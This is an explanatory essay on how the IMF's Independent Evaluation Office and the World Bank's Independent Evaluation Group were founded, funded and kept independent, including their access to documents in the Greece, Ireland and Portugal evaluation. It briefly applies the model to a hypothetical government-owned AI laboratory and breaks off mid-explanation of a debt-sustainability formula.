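# Independent evaluation offices at the IMF and World Bank, and whether an AI laboratory could have one

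## What are the two evaluation offices, and why do they report to boards?

The Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) of the International Monetary Fund and the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) of the World Bank Group are permanent units that judge the work of their own institutions. Their evaluators ask whether a loan, a policy or a piece of economic advice was well founded and whether it achieved its aims. Both offices report to boards of directors who represent the member states, and the institutions' managers cannot overrule the evaluators' conclusions. The IEO opened in 2001. The IEG grew out of a unit that began work in 1970 and was called the Operations Evaluation Department for decades.

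### Who answers to whom

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) helps countries that have run short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and service their debts abroad. It lends to them on conditions, regularly reviews the economies of all its members (called surveillance), and trains government officials. Nearly all of this depends on its economists. Before the IMF lends, they forecast the borrower's growth, tax revenue and exports. They also decide whether its public debt is sustainable, which means roughly that the government can keep paying without defaulting or making cuts that no government could carry through.

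The World Bank Group finances development through projects that often run for years. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development lends to governments, mostly in middle-income countries, and the International Development Association lends to governments of the poorest countries on very easy terms. The International Finance Corporation invests in private firms, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency insures investors against risks such as war or expropriation. The Group's experts include engineers and health specialists as well as economists. They help a borrower prepare a project, then supervise it and, when it closes, write a report on how it went.

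Governments own both institutions. Each member country names a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors leave most decisions to an Executive Board of about two dozen directors who work in Washington. The largest shareholders each have their own director, while most other countries share one. The Board approves loans and policies and oversees management, which directs the staff. Management consists of the Managing Director at the IMF or the President at the World Bank, and their deputies. IMF directors mostly decide by consensus, but they do so "in the shadow of voting power", as Collyns and Kim put it in *How Independent Evaluation Strengthens IMF Governance*, because the largest shareholders have the most votes.

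The board has authority over management and staff but gets its information from them. A director who has to vote on a loan reads a paper that the staff wrote and management cleared. If its growth forecast is too optimistic, the evidence may be in the staff's spreadsheets, or in an objection that a colleague in another department raised and then dropped. The director depends on the same staff to point out the paper's weaknesses.

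Several features of the IMF make this dependence worse. In a 2018 IEO study of IMF governance, many directors said that management still had the upper hand over the Board. Collyns and Kim trace this partly to management's control of information and partly to the directors' workload. The papers have grown longer and more complex. The median director stays less than two years, which leaves little time to learn how the institution works, let alone challenge it. Some directors also get little help from their capitals. The Managing Director chairs the Board, so the person whose staff wrote the paper also leads the discussion of it.

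Collyns and Kim wrote their chapter for a volume in which the IEO looked back on its second decade, so they had some reason to emphasize a gap that the IEO fills. But they also report that most of the directors and officials the evaluators interviewed considered the Board generally effective, especially compared with the boards of other international institutions. The IMF had also tried simpler remedies, such as giving directors more time to read papers before a meeting. These helped, but more time with a staff paper does not give a director a second source of information. An evaluation office can provide one because it employs people who have the training and time to follow the staff's analysis and who do not report to the staff's superiors.

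### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Evaluators judge whether a policy or operation made sense and worked, while a board's other checks on an institution answer different questions. In 2024, for instance, the IEO finished a study of the IMF's rules for unusually large loans. The study covered 38 lending arrangements. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), borrowers had done most of what they promised, but only about a third of the programs succeeded. The evaluators therefore looked for the fault in the programs' design, including overly optimistic forecasts.

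Auditors check whether controls work and whether people did what the rules or their own commitments required. The IMF's Office of Internal Audit does this when it follows up the IEO's recommendations. In its 2024 report, the office classified 91 actions that management had promised as finished, open or overdue. It leaves others to judge whether those actions were a good idea.

Investigators look for misconduct by particular people. In 2021, for example, the law firm WilmerHale reported to the World Bank's Board on irregular changes to the data behind the Bank's *Doing Business* country rankings, and on who had pressed staff to make them.

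An honest economist can follow every rule and still be badly wrong about a country's debt. Auditors and investigators would find little to report in such a case.

### How the World Bank's office began

The World Bank's evaluators first reported to management. In 1970 Robert McNamara, then the Bank's president, placed a small evaluation unit in his programming and budgeting department, where its head reported through the ordinary hierarchy to the president whose projects the unit judged. The unit became the Operations Evaluation Department in 1973. Peretz's *A Brief History of the IEO* credits the Executive Board with that change. By the mid-1970s, a director-general who answered to the Board was in charge of evaluation. The office, now called the Independent Evaluation Group, describes itself as independent of management and reporting directly to the Board.

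For about two decades, the IMF did not follow the World Bank's example. Until the late 1980s, Peretz writes, its Board and management thought independent evaluation was for development agencies and unsuited to an institution like the IMF.

### How the IMF came to have one

A few IMF directors began asking for an evaluation office between 1989 and 1992, and Michel Camdessus, the Managing Director, set up a task force. In January 1993 the task force presented the Board with a plan for what it called an independent office, but the Managing Director would have appointed the office's head and held that person to account. Most directors supported some version of the idea, led by the directors for Brazil and the United Kingdom. Camdessus promised to return quickly with an amended proposal so that the office could open in May. Management instead shelved the idea, citing a lack of consensus and a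 shortage of staff.

Over the next few years the opposition hardened. Peretz suggests that management may have feared an independent unit would end up "second-guessing" it, and he thinks that both Camdessus and his deputy, Stanley Fischer, shared the worry. Meanwhile, outside pressure for an evaluation office was growing. Before their 1995 summit in Halifax, the finance ministers of the G-7, a group of large, rich democracies whose directors have great influence on the Board, called for one.

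Camdessus thought that hiring outside experts for one job at a time would be cheaper and less bureaucratic than a standing office. He drew this conclusion from a review he had commissioned from Sir Alan Whittome of how the IMF had monitored its members' economies, especially Mexico's, before Mexico's financial crisis of 1994. In 1996 the Board agreed to try using outside experts for two or three years, under a committee of directors. Three panels followed. Kwesi Botchwey, a former finance minister of Ghana, led one on the IMF's lending to poor countries; John Crow, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, led one on its surveillance of members' economies; and the American economist Frederic Mishkin led one on its research.

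The panels did some good work. Crow's group urged the IMF to concentrate on the countries whose troubles could spread, and on the links between their financial sectors and the rest of their economies. The IEO would repeat that advice in several reports, and Peretz considered it still valid ten years later. But as a system the experiment disappointed the directors who reviewed it in 2000:

- Directors took so long to agree on topics and evaluators that they commissioned far fewer studies than they had planned.
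- Outsiders suspected that directors, who chose both, had steered away from sensitive topics and sharp critics.
- Most of the experts knew little about how the IMF worked inside, and some of their proposals were impractical.
- When the experts had delivered their reports they went home, and nobody followed up.

The directors' committee considered three options: continuing with outside panels, enlarging the IMF's internal audit office, or creating a permanent evaluation office. It rejected the panels because of the complaints above, and internal audit because that office reported to management, so its evaluations were unlikely to be independent or to be seen as independent. That left a permanent office under the Board. Since the directors' role in choosing topics had lost the panels some credibility, the committee wanted the new office to report directly to the Board but operate at "arms length"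 from it. The distance also mattered because the Board had approved the loans and policies that the evaluators would examine.

The IMF's handling of the East Asian financial crises of 1997 and 1998 had drawn wide criticism, and campaign groups had joined the G-7 in asking for an evaluator. Collyns and Kim describe the IEO as part of the response to the strains that followed the Asian crisis. Peretz's chronology suggests that the crisis mattered slightly less and the change of chair slightly more, because a majority of directors had wanted such an office since 1993. Camdessus retired as chair in February 2000 and left the decision to his successor, Horst Köhler, who knew independent evaluation from running the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and supported the proposal at once. The Board endorsed it in April and settled the terms of reference, the office's written mandate,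 in September. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former finance secretary of India, started work as the first director in July 2001. Camdessus changed his mind after retiring, and in 2007 he publicly backed the IEO's recommendations on aid to Africa.

*The IEO among its Peers*, by de las Casas and Pedraglio, describes how directors' concerns shaped the office's design. Directors worried that evaluators might disrupt delicate loan negotiations, so they added a clause against interfering with current operations. They also thought evaluation offices elsewhere were too big, not independent enough and full of people from the parent institution. The IEO therefore got a small budget and a rule that most of its staff must come from outside the IMF.

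### Size and output

The two offices still differ in scale, as the figures for the financial year 2026 show.

| | IEO (IMF) | IEG (World Bank Group) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $7.9 million | $47.4 million |
| Share of the parent's administrative budget | about 0.5 percent | 0.91 percent |
| Staff | 18 positions | 119 people |
| Yearly output | one or two broad evaluations | about 14 major reports and 500 checks of self-evaluations |
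| What it evaluates | IMF policies, lending, advice and internal workings, usually across many countries | single projects, country programs, themes and internal processes |

The IEO's budget and staffing figures come from its annual report. Its share is its budget divided by the IMF's net administrative budget for the same year, which was $1,551.7 million according to the IMF's *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget* (2026). The IEG's figures come from its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*, in which it also asked for $50.0 million for the financial year 2027. De las Casas and Pedraglio give the IEG a larger share, 1.4 percent in 2021. The difference is too large to be a change over time, so they probably divided by a narrower budget, perhaps the World Bank's without its two private-sector arms.

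Most of the IEG's outputs are validations. World Bank staff rate their own finished projects, and the IEG checks the ratings and may change them. It expected to complete about 500 validations in the financial year 2026 and about 645 in 2027, as the International Finance Corporation starts evaluating more of its investments. The IEG planned to spend only 17 percent of its money on validations in 2026, against 33 percent on its major reports, such as evaluations of the Bank's work on a theme or in one country over about ten years.

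The IEO does no validations or routine project reviews. It had completed 38 evaluations by September 2025. It finished another, on advice about taxes and public spending, that December (Independent Evaluation Office, *Progress Report to the IMFC*, 2026), and the Board discussed one on climate change in May 2026 (Independent Evaluation Office, *IEO Releases Evaluation of The IMF and Climate Change*, 2026). That makes 40 since August 2002, or fewer than two a year, whereas Ahluwalia had hoped for about five a year.

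De las Casas and Pedraglio defend the IEO's small number of reports, arguing that directors and managers can absorb only so many. Colleagues in larger offices told them that a high volume had produced mechanical responses and little change. Miguel de las Casas was a lead evaluator at the IEO, so he is partly defending his own office. Both authors concede the main objection, that staff have less reason to be careful when evaluators seldom review their work. An IMF economist can spend years working on a country without meeting an evaluator, while a World Bank manager who closes a loan to a government knows that the IEG will check the team's account of it.

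### Four depths of review

A board cannot tell from the number of reports how closely the evaluators examined the experts' reasoning. Evaluators may check only the paperwork, or they may also redo the analysis. A technical judgement, meaning a conclusion that rests on expert analysis, can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose IMF staff forecast that the economy of a country seeking a loan will grow by 3 percent next year. An evaluator can ask four questions about that forecast.

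1. Did the staff follow procedure? The evaluator checks that the team used the required template, sent the draft to the reviewing departments and answered their comments. This takes access to the file and very little economics.
2. Does the conclusion follow from the staff's own data? The evaluator opens the spreadsheet. Say the government plans to cut spending by 4 percent of national income, and the staff assume that each point of cuts takes half a point off growth. The cuts then cost 2 points, so the forecast of 3 percent requires an economy that would otherwise have grown by 5 percent, and the evaluator asks where the 5 percent comes from.
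3. Does a separate analysis agree? The evaluator builds a forecast with another model or other data and gets, say, 1 percent. The gap does not settle who is right, but it tells the Board that a competent person could have reached a different answer.
4. Did events bear it out? A year later the statistics office reports growth of 0.5 percent, so the staff were 2.5 points too high.

The fourth question is usually not decisive for a single forecast, because a drought can make a careful forecast wrong and a careless guess can turn out right. If forecasts of this sort typically miss by about 2 points in either direction, a miss of 2.5 points proves very little. Across forty forecasts with independent errors, chance alone would move the average error by only about 0.3 points (2 divided by the square root of 40), so an average overestimate of a full point would be strong evidence of optimism. The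 errors would not be independent if, for example, a world recession affected all forty forecasts at once. The Board can therefore learn most from outcomes when there are many similar cases and it has time to wait. A separate analysis can warn the Board before the money goes out, but only if the evaluators can do the staff's job about as well as the staff.

Several governments that jointly owned a frontier AI laboratory, one that builds the most capable AI models, would face the same difficulty, though no such laboratory appears to exist. Its directors would presumably be officials from finance, science or defence ministries, and they would eventually have to decide whether to release a model based on a finding that it cannot, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The laboratory's own researchers would have designed, run and interpreted the tests behind that finding. A director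 could ask whether the researchers had followed the agreed procedure and get a clear answer, but would not learn from it whether the finding was right. The owners might want their own technical audit office to check the finding itself, and the IMF and the World Bank have decades of experience with how much evaluators in that position can establish.

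## What keeps the evaluators independent of the people they judge?

An evaluation that finds fault with an IMF loan can embarrass the managers who proposed it, the economists who designed it and the directors who approved it. To protect themselves, they could pick a compliant head for the evaluation office, cut its budget, steer it towards harmless topics or soften its reports before anyone else reads them. Evaluators who will need a job from them in a year or two might also go easy on them without being pressured. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terms of Reference for the Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) contains most of the office's protections against such influence.

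### Appointing and dismissing the head

The Board appoints the IEO's director for six years. It can extend the term by up to a year in exceptional circumstances but cannot renew it, and a former director cannot join the IMF's regular staff. The director therefore has no staff job or second term to gain by pleasing management or the Board.

The ban on later employment covers only jobs on the IMF's regular staff, so a director can still go on to work for one of the governments that own the IMF. Ahluwalia, the first director, left in 2004 to become deputy chairman of India's Planning Commission. That was a fairly ordinary move for a former Indian finance secretary, but a director who hoped for a government post at home would have a reason to go easy on that government.

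The Board can also end the appointment at any time, and the terms of reference do not limit the grounds. Dismissal takes 70 percent of the Board's votes, and no country holds close to that share. The rule therefore protects a director from one powerful shareholder much better than from most shareholders acting together.

A Director-General heads the World Bank's IEG. Under a good-practice standard of the Evaluation Cooperation Group, a forum of evaluation offices that includes the IEG and the IEO, the governing board or its evaluation committee appoints the head of an evaluation office. The Bank's president still announces the appointment. Jim Yong Kim announced Alison Evans's in October 2018, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank appoints Independent Evaluation Group Director and Inspection Panel member* (2019). David Malpass announced the appointment of her successor, Sabine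 Bernabè, whom the World Bank (2023) described as reporting to the Board. Evans had earlier spent six years at the Bank as a senior economist, while Bernabè came from running evaluation at the European Investment Bank.

*World Bank Group Evaluation Principles* (World Bank Group, 2019) gives no term of office for the Director-General. An outside panel that reviewed the IEG had earlier recommended a non-renewable five-year term with no job in the Bank Group afterwards (World Bank Group, 2015). That would have brought the post close to the IEO's model.

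### The budget

The IEO's director draws up the office's budget in consultation with the executive directors, outside the process that management and its budget office control. The Board approves it, and the IMF appends it to the Board's own budget. Management therefore cannot cut the IEO's next budget in response to a harsh report, although the IEO must follow the IMF's ordinary spending controls.

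The Board could make such a cut, and could also keep the office too small to cause much trouble. Its directors wanted a small office from the start. García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) nevertheless considered the budget adequate in *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, a review the Board commissioned. They thought the IEO's three teams were enough for two evaluations a year, but that the Board should consider whether the IMF's widening mandate required more.

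Under the World Bank's principles, the Board directly supervises the budget, staffing and work plan of the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), and none of these needs management's approval. In its *FY26 Work Program and Budget and FY27-28 Indicative Plan*, the IEG justified its request for financial year 2026 partly by citing the indicative budget it had already shown to two Board committees. The evaluators at both institutions therefore depend on directors for money rather than on the managers whose work they judge.

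### Who chooses the topics

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) does so few evaluations that most of the IMF's work goes unexamined at any one time, so a manager who could influence the choice of topics would hardly need to influence the reports. Under the *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), the office collects suggestions from directors, management, staff and the public, and narrows them to about ten. The IEO's director presents the list to the executive directors at a seminar, listens to their views, and then chooses alone, without the Board's endorsement. García-Silva and colleagues single out this arrangement when they report that people generally see the IEO as more independent than the evaluators of other international financial institutions.

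This arrangement removes the suspicion about the outside panels of the 1990s, whose topics the executive directors had picked themselves, but it cannot prevent informal influence. In a survey of IMF staff for the 2024 review, 75 percent of respondents thought the IEO had a lot of influence over its topics, but 68 percent said the same of the Board and 43 percent of senior management. García-Silva and colleagues also found no written record of the discussions behind the list, or of why the director had chosen some topics and rejected others. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the director chose freely or gave in to pressure.

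The IEO's 2025 policy follows a recommendation to publish its criteria for choosing topics. The criteria are a topic's strategic importance, the IMF's current priorities, concerns raised by people inside or outside the IMF, and a balance across activities and groups of countries. These are broad enough to justify almost any choice. The director must now give the Board and management the reasons for a choice, but need not explain why another topic was not chosen.

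The Board can also shape the IEO's work more directly, by initiating evaluations itself. The IMF's *Director, Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) Terms of Reference*, a separate document on the director's duties, requires the director to support these evaluations and rearrange the work program to fit them in. In a small office, a Board request could displace a topic the director would otherwise have chosen.

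Evaluators who choose their own topics can also avoid awkward ones without anyone asking them to. By 2010 the IEO had published only two evaluations of a single country. One was on Jordan, which counted as a safe subject because it had already ended its lending relationship with the IMF. The other was on Argentina, which led to a fierce debate in the Board. Two cases are too few to show that the evaluators were timid, especially since a study of many countries can teach the IMF more than a study of one.

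The World Bank's rules give the IEG less freedom to choose its topics. The Bank's principles define "functional independence" as the evaluators' ability to decide what to evaluate and how. In practice, the IEG consults management and the Board's Committee on Development Effectiveness, which oversees its work, and then seeks formal approval for its program. It considers, among other factors, how interested the Board and management are in a topic and whether they have the capacity to absorb the findings. Management has no veto, but a topic that neither it nor the Board wants is less likely to be chosen. Under the Evaluation Cooperation Group's standard, an evaluation office's budget depends mainly on its work program, so a board that approves the program also largely determines the budget.

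The IEG has one advantage over the IEO in staying independent. It routinely checks every finished World Bank project, so nobody can keep it from checking an embarrassing one.

### Who can change a report

The IEO is solely responsible for drafting its reports. It shows the drafts to management and staff, and the IMF's Strategy, Policy and Review Department coordinates the departments' comments. The evaluators may reject any comment. Once the IEO's director has approved the final version, nobody may change it except to correct minor factual errors. Management puts its disagreements in a separate statement, which the IMF publishes beside the report.

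The people being criticized can thus dispute the evaluators' reports in public but cannot edit them. Their objections may be right, since the staff know the material best. In the 2024 review's survey, some staff complained that evaluators arrived with preconceived ideas, and respondents wanted the IEO to take more account of their comments and factual corrections. Because an independent office is free to reject such comments, it has to persuade its critics that it has considered them.

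The Board's one power over a finished report is to prevent or delay its publication. The terms of reference create a strong presumption that the IEO will publish promptly, unless the Board decides otherwise in exceptional circumstances. Indonesia's government asked for a delay in publishing an early IEO evaluation of the financial crises in Indonesia, Korea and Brazil. IMF management opposed releasing the report because it feared for the institution's credibility in East Asia. The Board's discussion and the publication were both delayed, but the report came out in 2003. Even when the text is unchanged, such a delay helps the people the report criticizes, because fewer readers care about an old crisis.

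Another rule deals with private lobbying by executive directors. The IEO's director may talk to them individually, but must make any information given to one available to the others, so a large shareholder has no right to an early private briefing.

Rules about appointments and money do little to protect evaluators from pressure outside the institution. A 2003 IEO report found little evidence for common criticisms of IMF lending, including that it forced the same budget cuts on every country and made governments spend less on social programs. IEO staff then worried that campaign groups would take these favorable findings as a sign of bias and distrust the rest of the report. Evaluators can be tempted to find fault to look independent, as well as to withhold criticism to get promoted. The IEO's policy counters both temptations by relying on what it calls behavioral independence, which means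 impartial evaluators backed by outside reviewers and workshops that test the drafts.

### Insiders, outsiders and their next jobs

The IEO's director hires the evaluators without needing approval from IMF staff, and most of the full-time employees must come from outside the IMF. The evaluators take instructions about their work only from the director or someone the director has delegated authority to. The director must give the Board two weeks' notice before appointing, promoting or dismissing a senior employee, but does not need its consent.

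An office with no insiders would struggle. Someone who has worked on an IMF lending program knows which departments review a forecast, how colleagues politely word a serious objection, and where to find earlier drafts containing objections that were later removed. Outsiders have to learn all this, and the panels of the 1990s showed how easily even clever outsiders can recommend something impractical. But an insider who wants to return to the regular staff may soon be working for the manager whose program they have just criticized. IMF officials worried that such an evaluator would avoid pressing a reluctant manager for sensitive information, or would leave out findings that might embarrass a future boss or a member government.

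A ban on evaluators returning to the regular staff would help keep them independent, but it would also make them harder to recruit. When the IMF's Board discussed the task force's plan in January 1993, an executive director named Prader warned against staffing rules that would split the staff in two. He thought ambitious economists would then try to avoid secondment (a temporary transfer) to the evaluation office. World Bank staff already widely believed that a move to the Operations Evaluation Department would end a career, and the department struggled for years to recruit. The Bank eventually abandoned its "one-way rule" on moves into the department, accepting some risk that evaluators would protect their career prospects in return for a better chance of attracting good people.

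The IMF falls somewhere between the two. Its strictest rule bars the IEO's director from ever joining the regular staff. At the time of the 2024 review, senior evaluators had to wait out a cooling-off period before they could take a staff job. No evaluator had a permanent post, and even the so-called permanent employees worked on contracts of two or three years, for at most twelve years in total.

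García-Silva and colleagues wanted to scrap the twelve-year limit and saw little sense in the cooling-off period. They argued that former evaluators would still face the significant hurdle of the IMF's regular recruitment. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the IMF runs that recruitment and a grudge over critical evaluations could do the most damage there. Short contracts make the problem worse and extend it to outsiders. An academic who joins the IEO for three years with no previous IMF career may well be hoping to start one.

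The Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, objected to changing the rules for a different reason. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the External Evaluation* (2024), she argued that separate personnel policies for the IEO would conflict with the Board's wish to simplify and harmonize the IMF's procedures. That is a reasonable concern for a large employer, but without separate policies, an office independent of management still operates largely under personnel rules written for management's staff.

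Prader's fear seems to have been well founded. In the survey for the 2024 review, 10 percent of respondents thought that working at the IEO would advance their careers (compared with 10 percent in 2012 and 8 percent in 2017), 48 percent thought it would not, and the rest were unsure. Even so, 39 percent said they would consider working there. Some staff who wrote comments had the opposite concern and doubted the IEO's independence because it employed former senior IMF staff.

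The World Bank's principles call for the best possible combination of internal and external experts and set no quota for outsiders. The panel that reviewed the IEG in 2015 was more worried about the evaluators' distance from everyone else, which can become so great that the people they judge stop listening. It found that the IEG interpreted independence in a way that isolated it, and paid too little attention to whether anyone used its work.

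### Does the IMF's staff believe in the IEO's independence?

The same survey included a question about how independent the IEO was from management and staff. Earlier reviewers had also asked IMF staff this question in 2012 and 2017.

| Answer (percent of respondents) | 2012 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very independent | 15 | 42 | 11 |
| Independent | 47 | 36 | 48 |
| Somewhat independent | 28 | 15 | 33 |
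| Not independent, or not at all | 10 | 6 | 8 |

In 2023, 59 percent chose one of the top two answers, down about 20 percentage points from 2017. García-Silva and colleagues wrote in their main text that the staff's broadly positive view had not markedly changed, and acknowledged the fall in a footnote. That description was generous to the IEO, but the fall is weaker evidence than it appears.

Only 146 people answered this question, and response rates for the review's surveys were around 10 to 15 percent, well below those of earlier reviews. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points between two random samples of at least 146 staff, but these respondents chose whether to reply, so they were not a random sample. If a smaller share of contented staff replied in 2023 than in 2017, the figures would have dropped even if nobody had changed their mind.

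Two other results also suggest caution. The 2023 figure is close to the 62 percent of 2012, so 2017 may have been the unusual year. And 66 percent of respondents rated the independence of the IEO's reports as good or very good in 2023, the same share as in 2017. The survey is better evidence that few people reject the IEO's independence outright, since at most a tenth of respondents in each of the three years said that it lacked independence.

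### Is it enough to report to the Board?

Most of the protections described so far keep management away from the evaluators by giving power to the Board. But the Board approved much of what the evaluators examine. If the IEO concludes that a program rested on an implausible forecast, it is also saying that the directors accepted one. Some of those directors represent the borrower, and others may represent governments that pressed for the loan because their own banks were owed money. They all have some reason to prefer a lenient report, and together they control the IEO director's job, the office's budget and, in exceptional cases, whether a report is published.

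The IMF says the IEO works at arm's length from the Board as well. The Board cannot veto a topic or rewrite a finding. In her 2024 statement, Georgieva called this distance crucial to the IEO's independence and credibility because the Board conducts all surveillance and approves all lending.

The Board's composition also helps, because directors with competing interests seldom all want the same thing from an evaluation. A finding that annoys a borrower may please a creditor. Because directors serve only briefly, many of those who discuss an evaluation never voted on the loans in it, although they inherit their governments' positions. The IEO has also been willing to study the Board itself, in a 2008 evaluation of the IMF's governance and an update ten years later.

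These safeguards would be weakest if nearly all the large shareholders had backed the same decision and did not want it re-examined. Few directors would then dissent and defend the evaluators, and the 70 percent needed for a dismissal might be attainable. The IEO director's terms of reference also contain two instructions that are in tension: to act on independent judgement and to take account of the Board's reactions to the IEO's reports. A confident director can do both, but a nervous one could learn from those reactions to leave out findings the Board would dislike.

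Among 52 respondents from executive directors' offices, finance ministries and central banks, 88 percent said in the 2024 review's survey that they were satisfied or very satisfied with the IEO's work, and none were dissatisfied. This may be because the evaluations are good or because the IEO rarely upsets influential people, and we cannot tell which from a satisfaction survey.

Distance from the Board also has a drawback, though not for management. García-Silva and colleagues wanted the IEO to meet directors more often, show a Board committee its interim findings, and speak at Board meetings on policies that followed from its recommendations. Georgieva objected to the last two. She argued that sharing interim findings could commit evaluators to conclusions too early, and that it would be hard to separate the IEO's recommendations from everything else in a debate on a policy paper. She preferred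 to have staff work with the IEO beforehand and, if necessary, to hold a separate committee meeting. Her objections have some force, but under her approach directors would still consider a new policy with management's staff there to explain it and no statement from the evaluators who had studied the old one.

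## What may the evaluators see, and what happened over Greece?

The IMF's management cannot dismiss the IEO's director or rewrite the office's reports. But management and staff hold most of the evidence the evaluators need, including the forecasts behind a loan, the emails in which economists argued over them, and the notes of meetings with the borrower. Evaluators who cannot get this material have to work from what the IMF chose to publish and what people remember.

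### The right to papers and interviews

The 2025 evaluation policy of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office requires IMF staff to supply the documents, data and other information that evaluators request. The evaluators usually write to the department concerned and try to be specific about what they want. Staff must also accept requests for interviews. The evaluators contact each person directly, without telling management, the Board or other staff, so an economist can describe how her department changed a forecast without her manager knowing she spoke to them. The evaluators keep the views they hear confidential.

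Staff can withhold information on three grounds:

- Legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between the IMF and its lawyers.
- Personnel files are off limits, including the personal details of job candidates.
- Some of management's communications fall within what the IMF calls a "zone of privacy". It covers confidential communications of the Managing Director and the deputies with people or institutions outside the IMF, and those within and between their immediate offices.

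If a department and the IEO disagree about a request, they turn to the chair of the Evaluation Committee, the group of executive directors that oversees evaluation for the Board. The chair tries to mediate. If that fails, the IEO can appeal to the full Board, which has the final say.

The zone of privacy matters most in politically sensitive cases. Suppose a finance minister calls the Managing Director and asks for a more optimistic forecast of how budget cuts will affect the economy. The evaluators have no right to see a note of that call. If the Managing Director then writes to the department that prepares the forecast, they can ask for the letter and interview the economists who received it. So they can often see that a forecast changed, but may be unable to show why. One argument for the exception is that a minister who is privately considering a default might say less to the Managing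 Director if evaluators could later read the conversation, and a leak could start the panic that both of them want to prevent.

The evaluators may also see more than they can publish. If a government gave the IMF information in confidence, the IEO needs that government's consent to disclose it. A 2017 IMF memorandum allows the evaluators to attend Board meetings relevant to their work, except those with restricted attendance. The chair of the Evaluation Committee advises on doubtful cases.

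The standard for the World Bank's evaluators is broader. The Evaluation Cooperation Group calls for an evaluation office to have unrestricted access to its institution's staff and records. The IEG usually doesn't need anything like a note of a minister's telephone call. For a road project, most of the evidence is in the supervision reports and the accounts, and evaluators can inspect the road. In a financial crisis, though, a few senior people may settle the main question in a week of private conversations.

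### Three very large loans

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) describes the hardest test of the evaluators' access. In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that its budget deficit for the year would be about 12.8 percent of national income, up from an earlier estimate of 3.6 percent. Over the following months investors demanded ever higher interest to lend to Greece, and in April 2010 the government asked for help. The IMF lent jointly with Greece's partners in the euro area, and its staff worked alongside officials of the European Commission and the European Central Bank. People called the three institutions the troika.

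The IMF promised Greece €30 billion in May 2010, and European governments promised €80 billion. The IMF then promised Ireland €22.5 billion that December and Portugal €26 billion in May 2011. A member can normally borrow up to six times its quota (its financial contribution to the IMF) over the life of a program, but each of these loans was more than twenty times the borrower's quota. Between the financial years 2011 and 2014, the three countries accounted for nearly 80 percent of the IMF's lending.

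Ireland and Portugal could borrow from private investors again when their programs ended. Greece's economy shrank by more than a quarter between 2007 and 2013. Critics accused the IMF of lending on terms that European governments had dictated, and of treating Europe more kindly than it had treated Asia or Latin America. The evaluators planned to ask whether the way the IMF dealt with the euro area had compromised its best economic judgement. To answer that, they would need to know what the IMF's economists had thought in early 2010 and who had overruled them.

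### Could the IEO evaluate Greece at all?

The IEO was about to begin its evaluation in early 2015 when several executive directors and senior IMF officials objected. The IEO's terms of reference require it to avoid interfering with current programs. The IMF had cancelled the 2010 Greek loan in March 2012 and replaced it with a four-year loan that was still running. The objectors argued that the new loan continued the old one and could not be separated from it, so any evaluation of the IMF's work in Greece would breach the terms of reference.

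On that reading, the IMF could keep a failed program away from its evaluators for years by replacing it with another one. But in 2002 the Board had strongly supported evaluating a loan to Brazil while the loan was still running, and in 2015 most directors did not share the objectors' view. The IEO followed the majority's interpretation and studied only programs that had expired or been cancelled before 2015. It therefore covered the first Greek loan and the loans to Ireland and Portugal, but not the second Greek loan or a loan to Cyprus.

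The IMF cancelled both of those loans in early 2016, when the evaluators had nearly finished. Adding them then would have delayed the report considerably. Because of the dispute, the IEO's report did not evaluate the IMF's program in Greece after March 2012.

Directors and officials had never agreed about the scope, which also made the rest of the work harder because the evaluators did not know how much cooperation to expect. An official who believes an evaluation breaks the rules has little reason to search old files for it.

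### The missing papers

IMF staff gave the evaluators a large volume of internal documents, and some went to considerable trouble to find more. But the evaluators learned that people had prepared many papers outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. On some sensitive matters, nobody could find any written record.

Other documents had been available all along, but the IEO needed more than a year to get some of them. The evaluators received some sensitive documents only after they had asked the Managing Director, Christine Lagarde, to intervene and had sent a draft of their report to the staff for comment. They obtained staff papers on the Board's informal meetings after the Evaluation Committee clarified the terms of access in April 2016, three months before the Board discussed the finished report.

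Even then, it could not say it had seen everything relevant. In some cases the evaluators could not determine who made a decision or what that person knew at the time, and they could not assess the relative roles of management and staff. This was a serious gap in a study of whether politics had overridden the staff's advice.

One gap in the evaluators' evidence concerned the months before the Greek loan, when management set up small task forces to prepare for various contingencies. The task forces worked so secretly that few people at the IMF knew they existed, and the evaluators saw only some of their written reports. The evaluators could not tell whether the task forces had considered alternatives, such as making a smaller loan while the banks agreed not to pull their money out, or helping the Europeans design a program without lending anything. They could say only that these options had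 not been discussed openly, including with the Board.

The evaluators filled some of the gaps by interviewing the current and previous Managing Directors, executive directors and senior staff, along with officials in the borrowing countries, the large euro-area governments and the European institutions. They also commissioned background papers from academics and former senior IMF staff who had played no part in the decisions. The interviews yielded a good deal, but the people interviewed were recalling events from five years earlier and had reputations at stake, so a memo written in April 2010 would have been better evidence of what its author believed then.

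In April 2016 the evaluators showed a preliminary version of the report to an advisory panel. One of its members was Michel Camdessus, who had shelved the first plan for an evaluation office when he was Managing Director. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of a High-Level Advisory Panel*, the panel questioned whether the terms of reference were clear about access to documents. Some members asked who had the final authority to decide which documents the IMF could withhold. The panel thought the credibility of the IEO's reports was at stake and wanted the Board to take up the matter with some urgency.

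### The doubts about Greek debt

The evaluators still managed to reconstruct much of what had happened. The central question in 2010 was whether Greece's debt was sustainable, that is, whether the government could realistically keep paying it. Economists judge this by projecting the debt as a share of national income:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − budget surplus before interest

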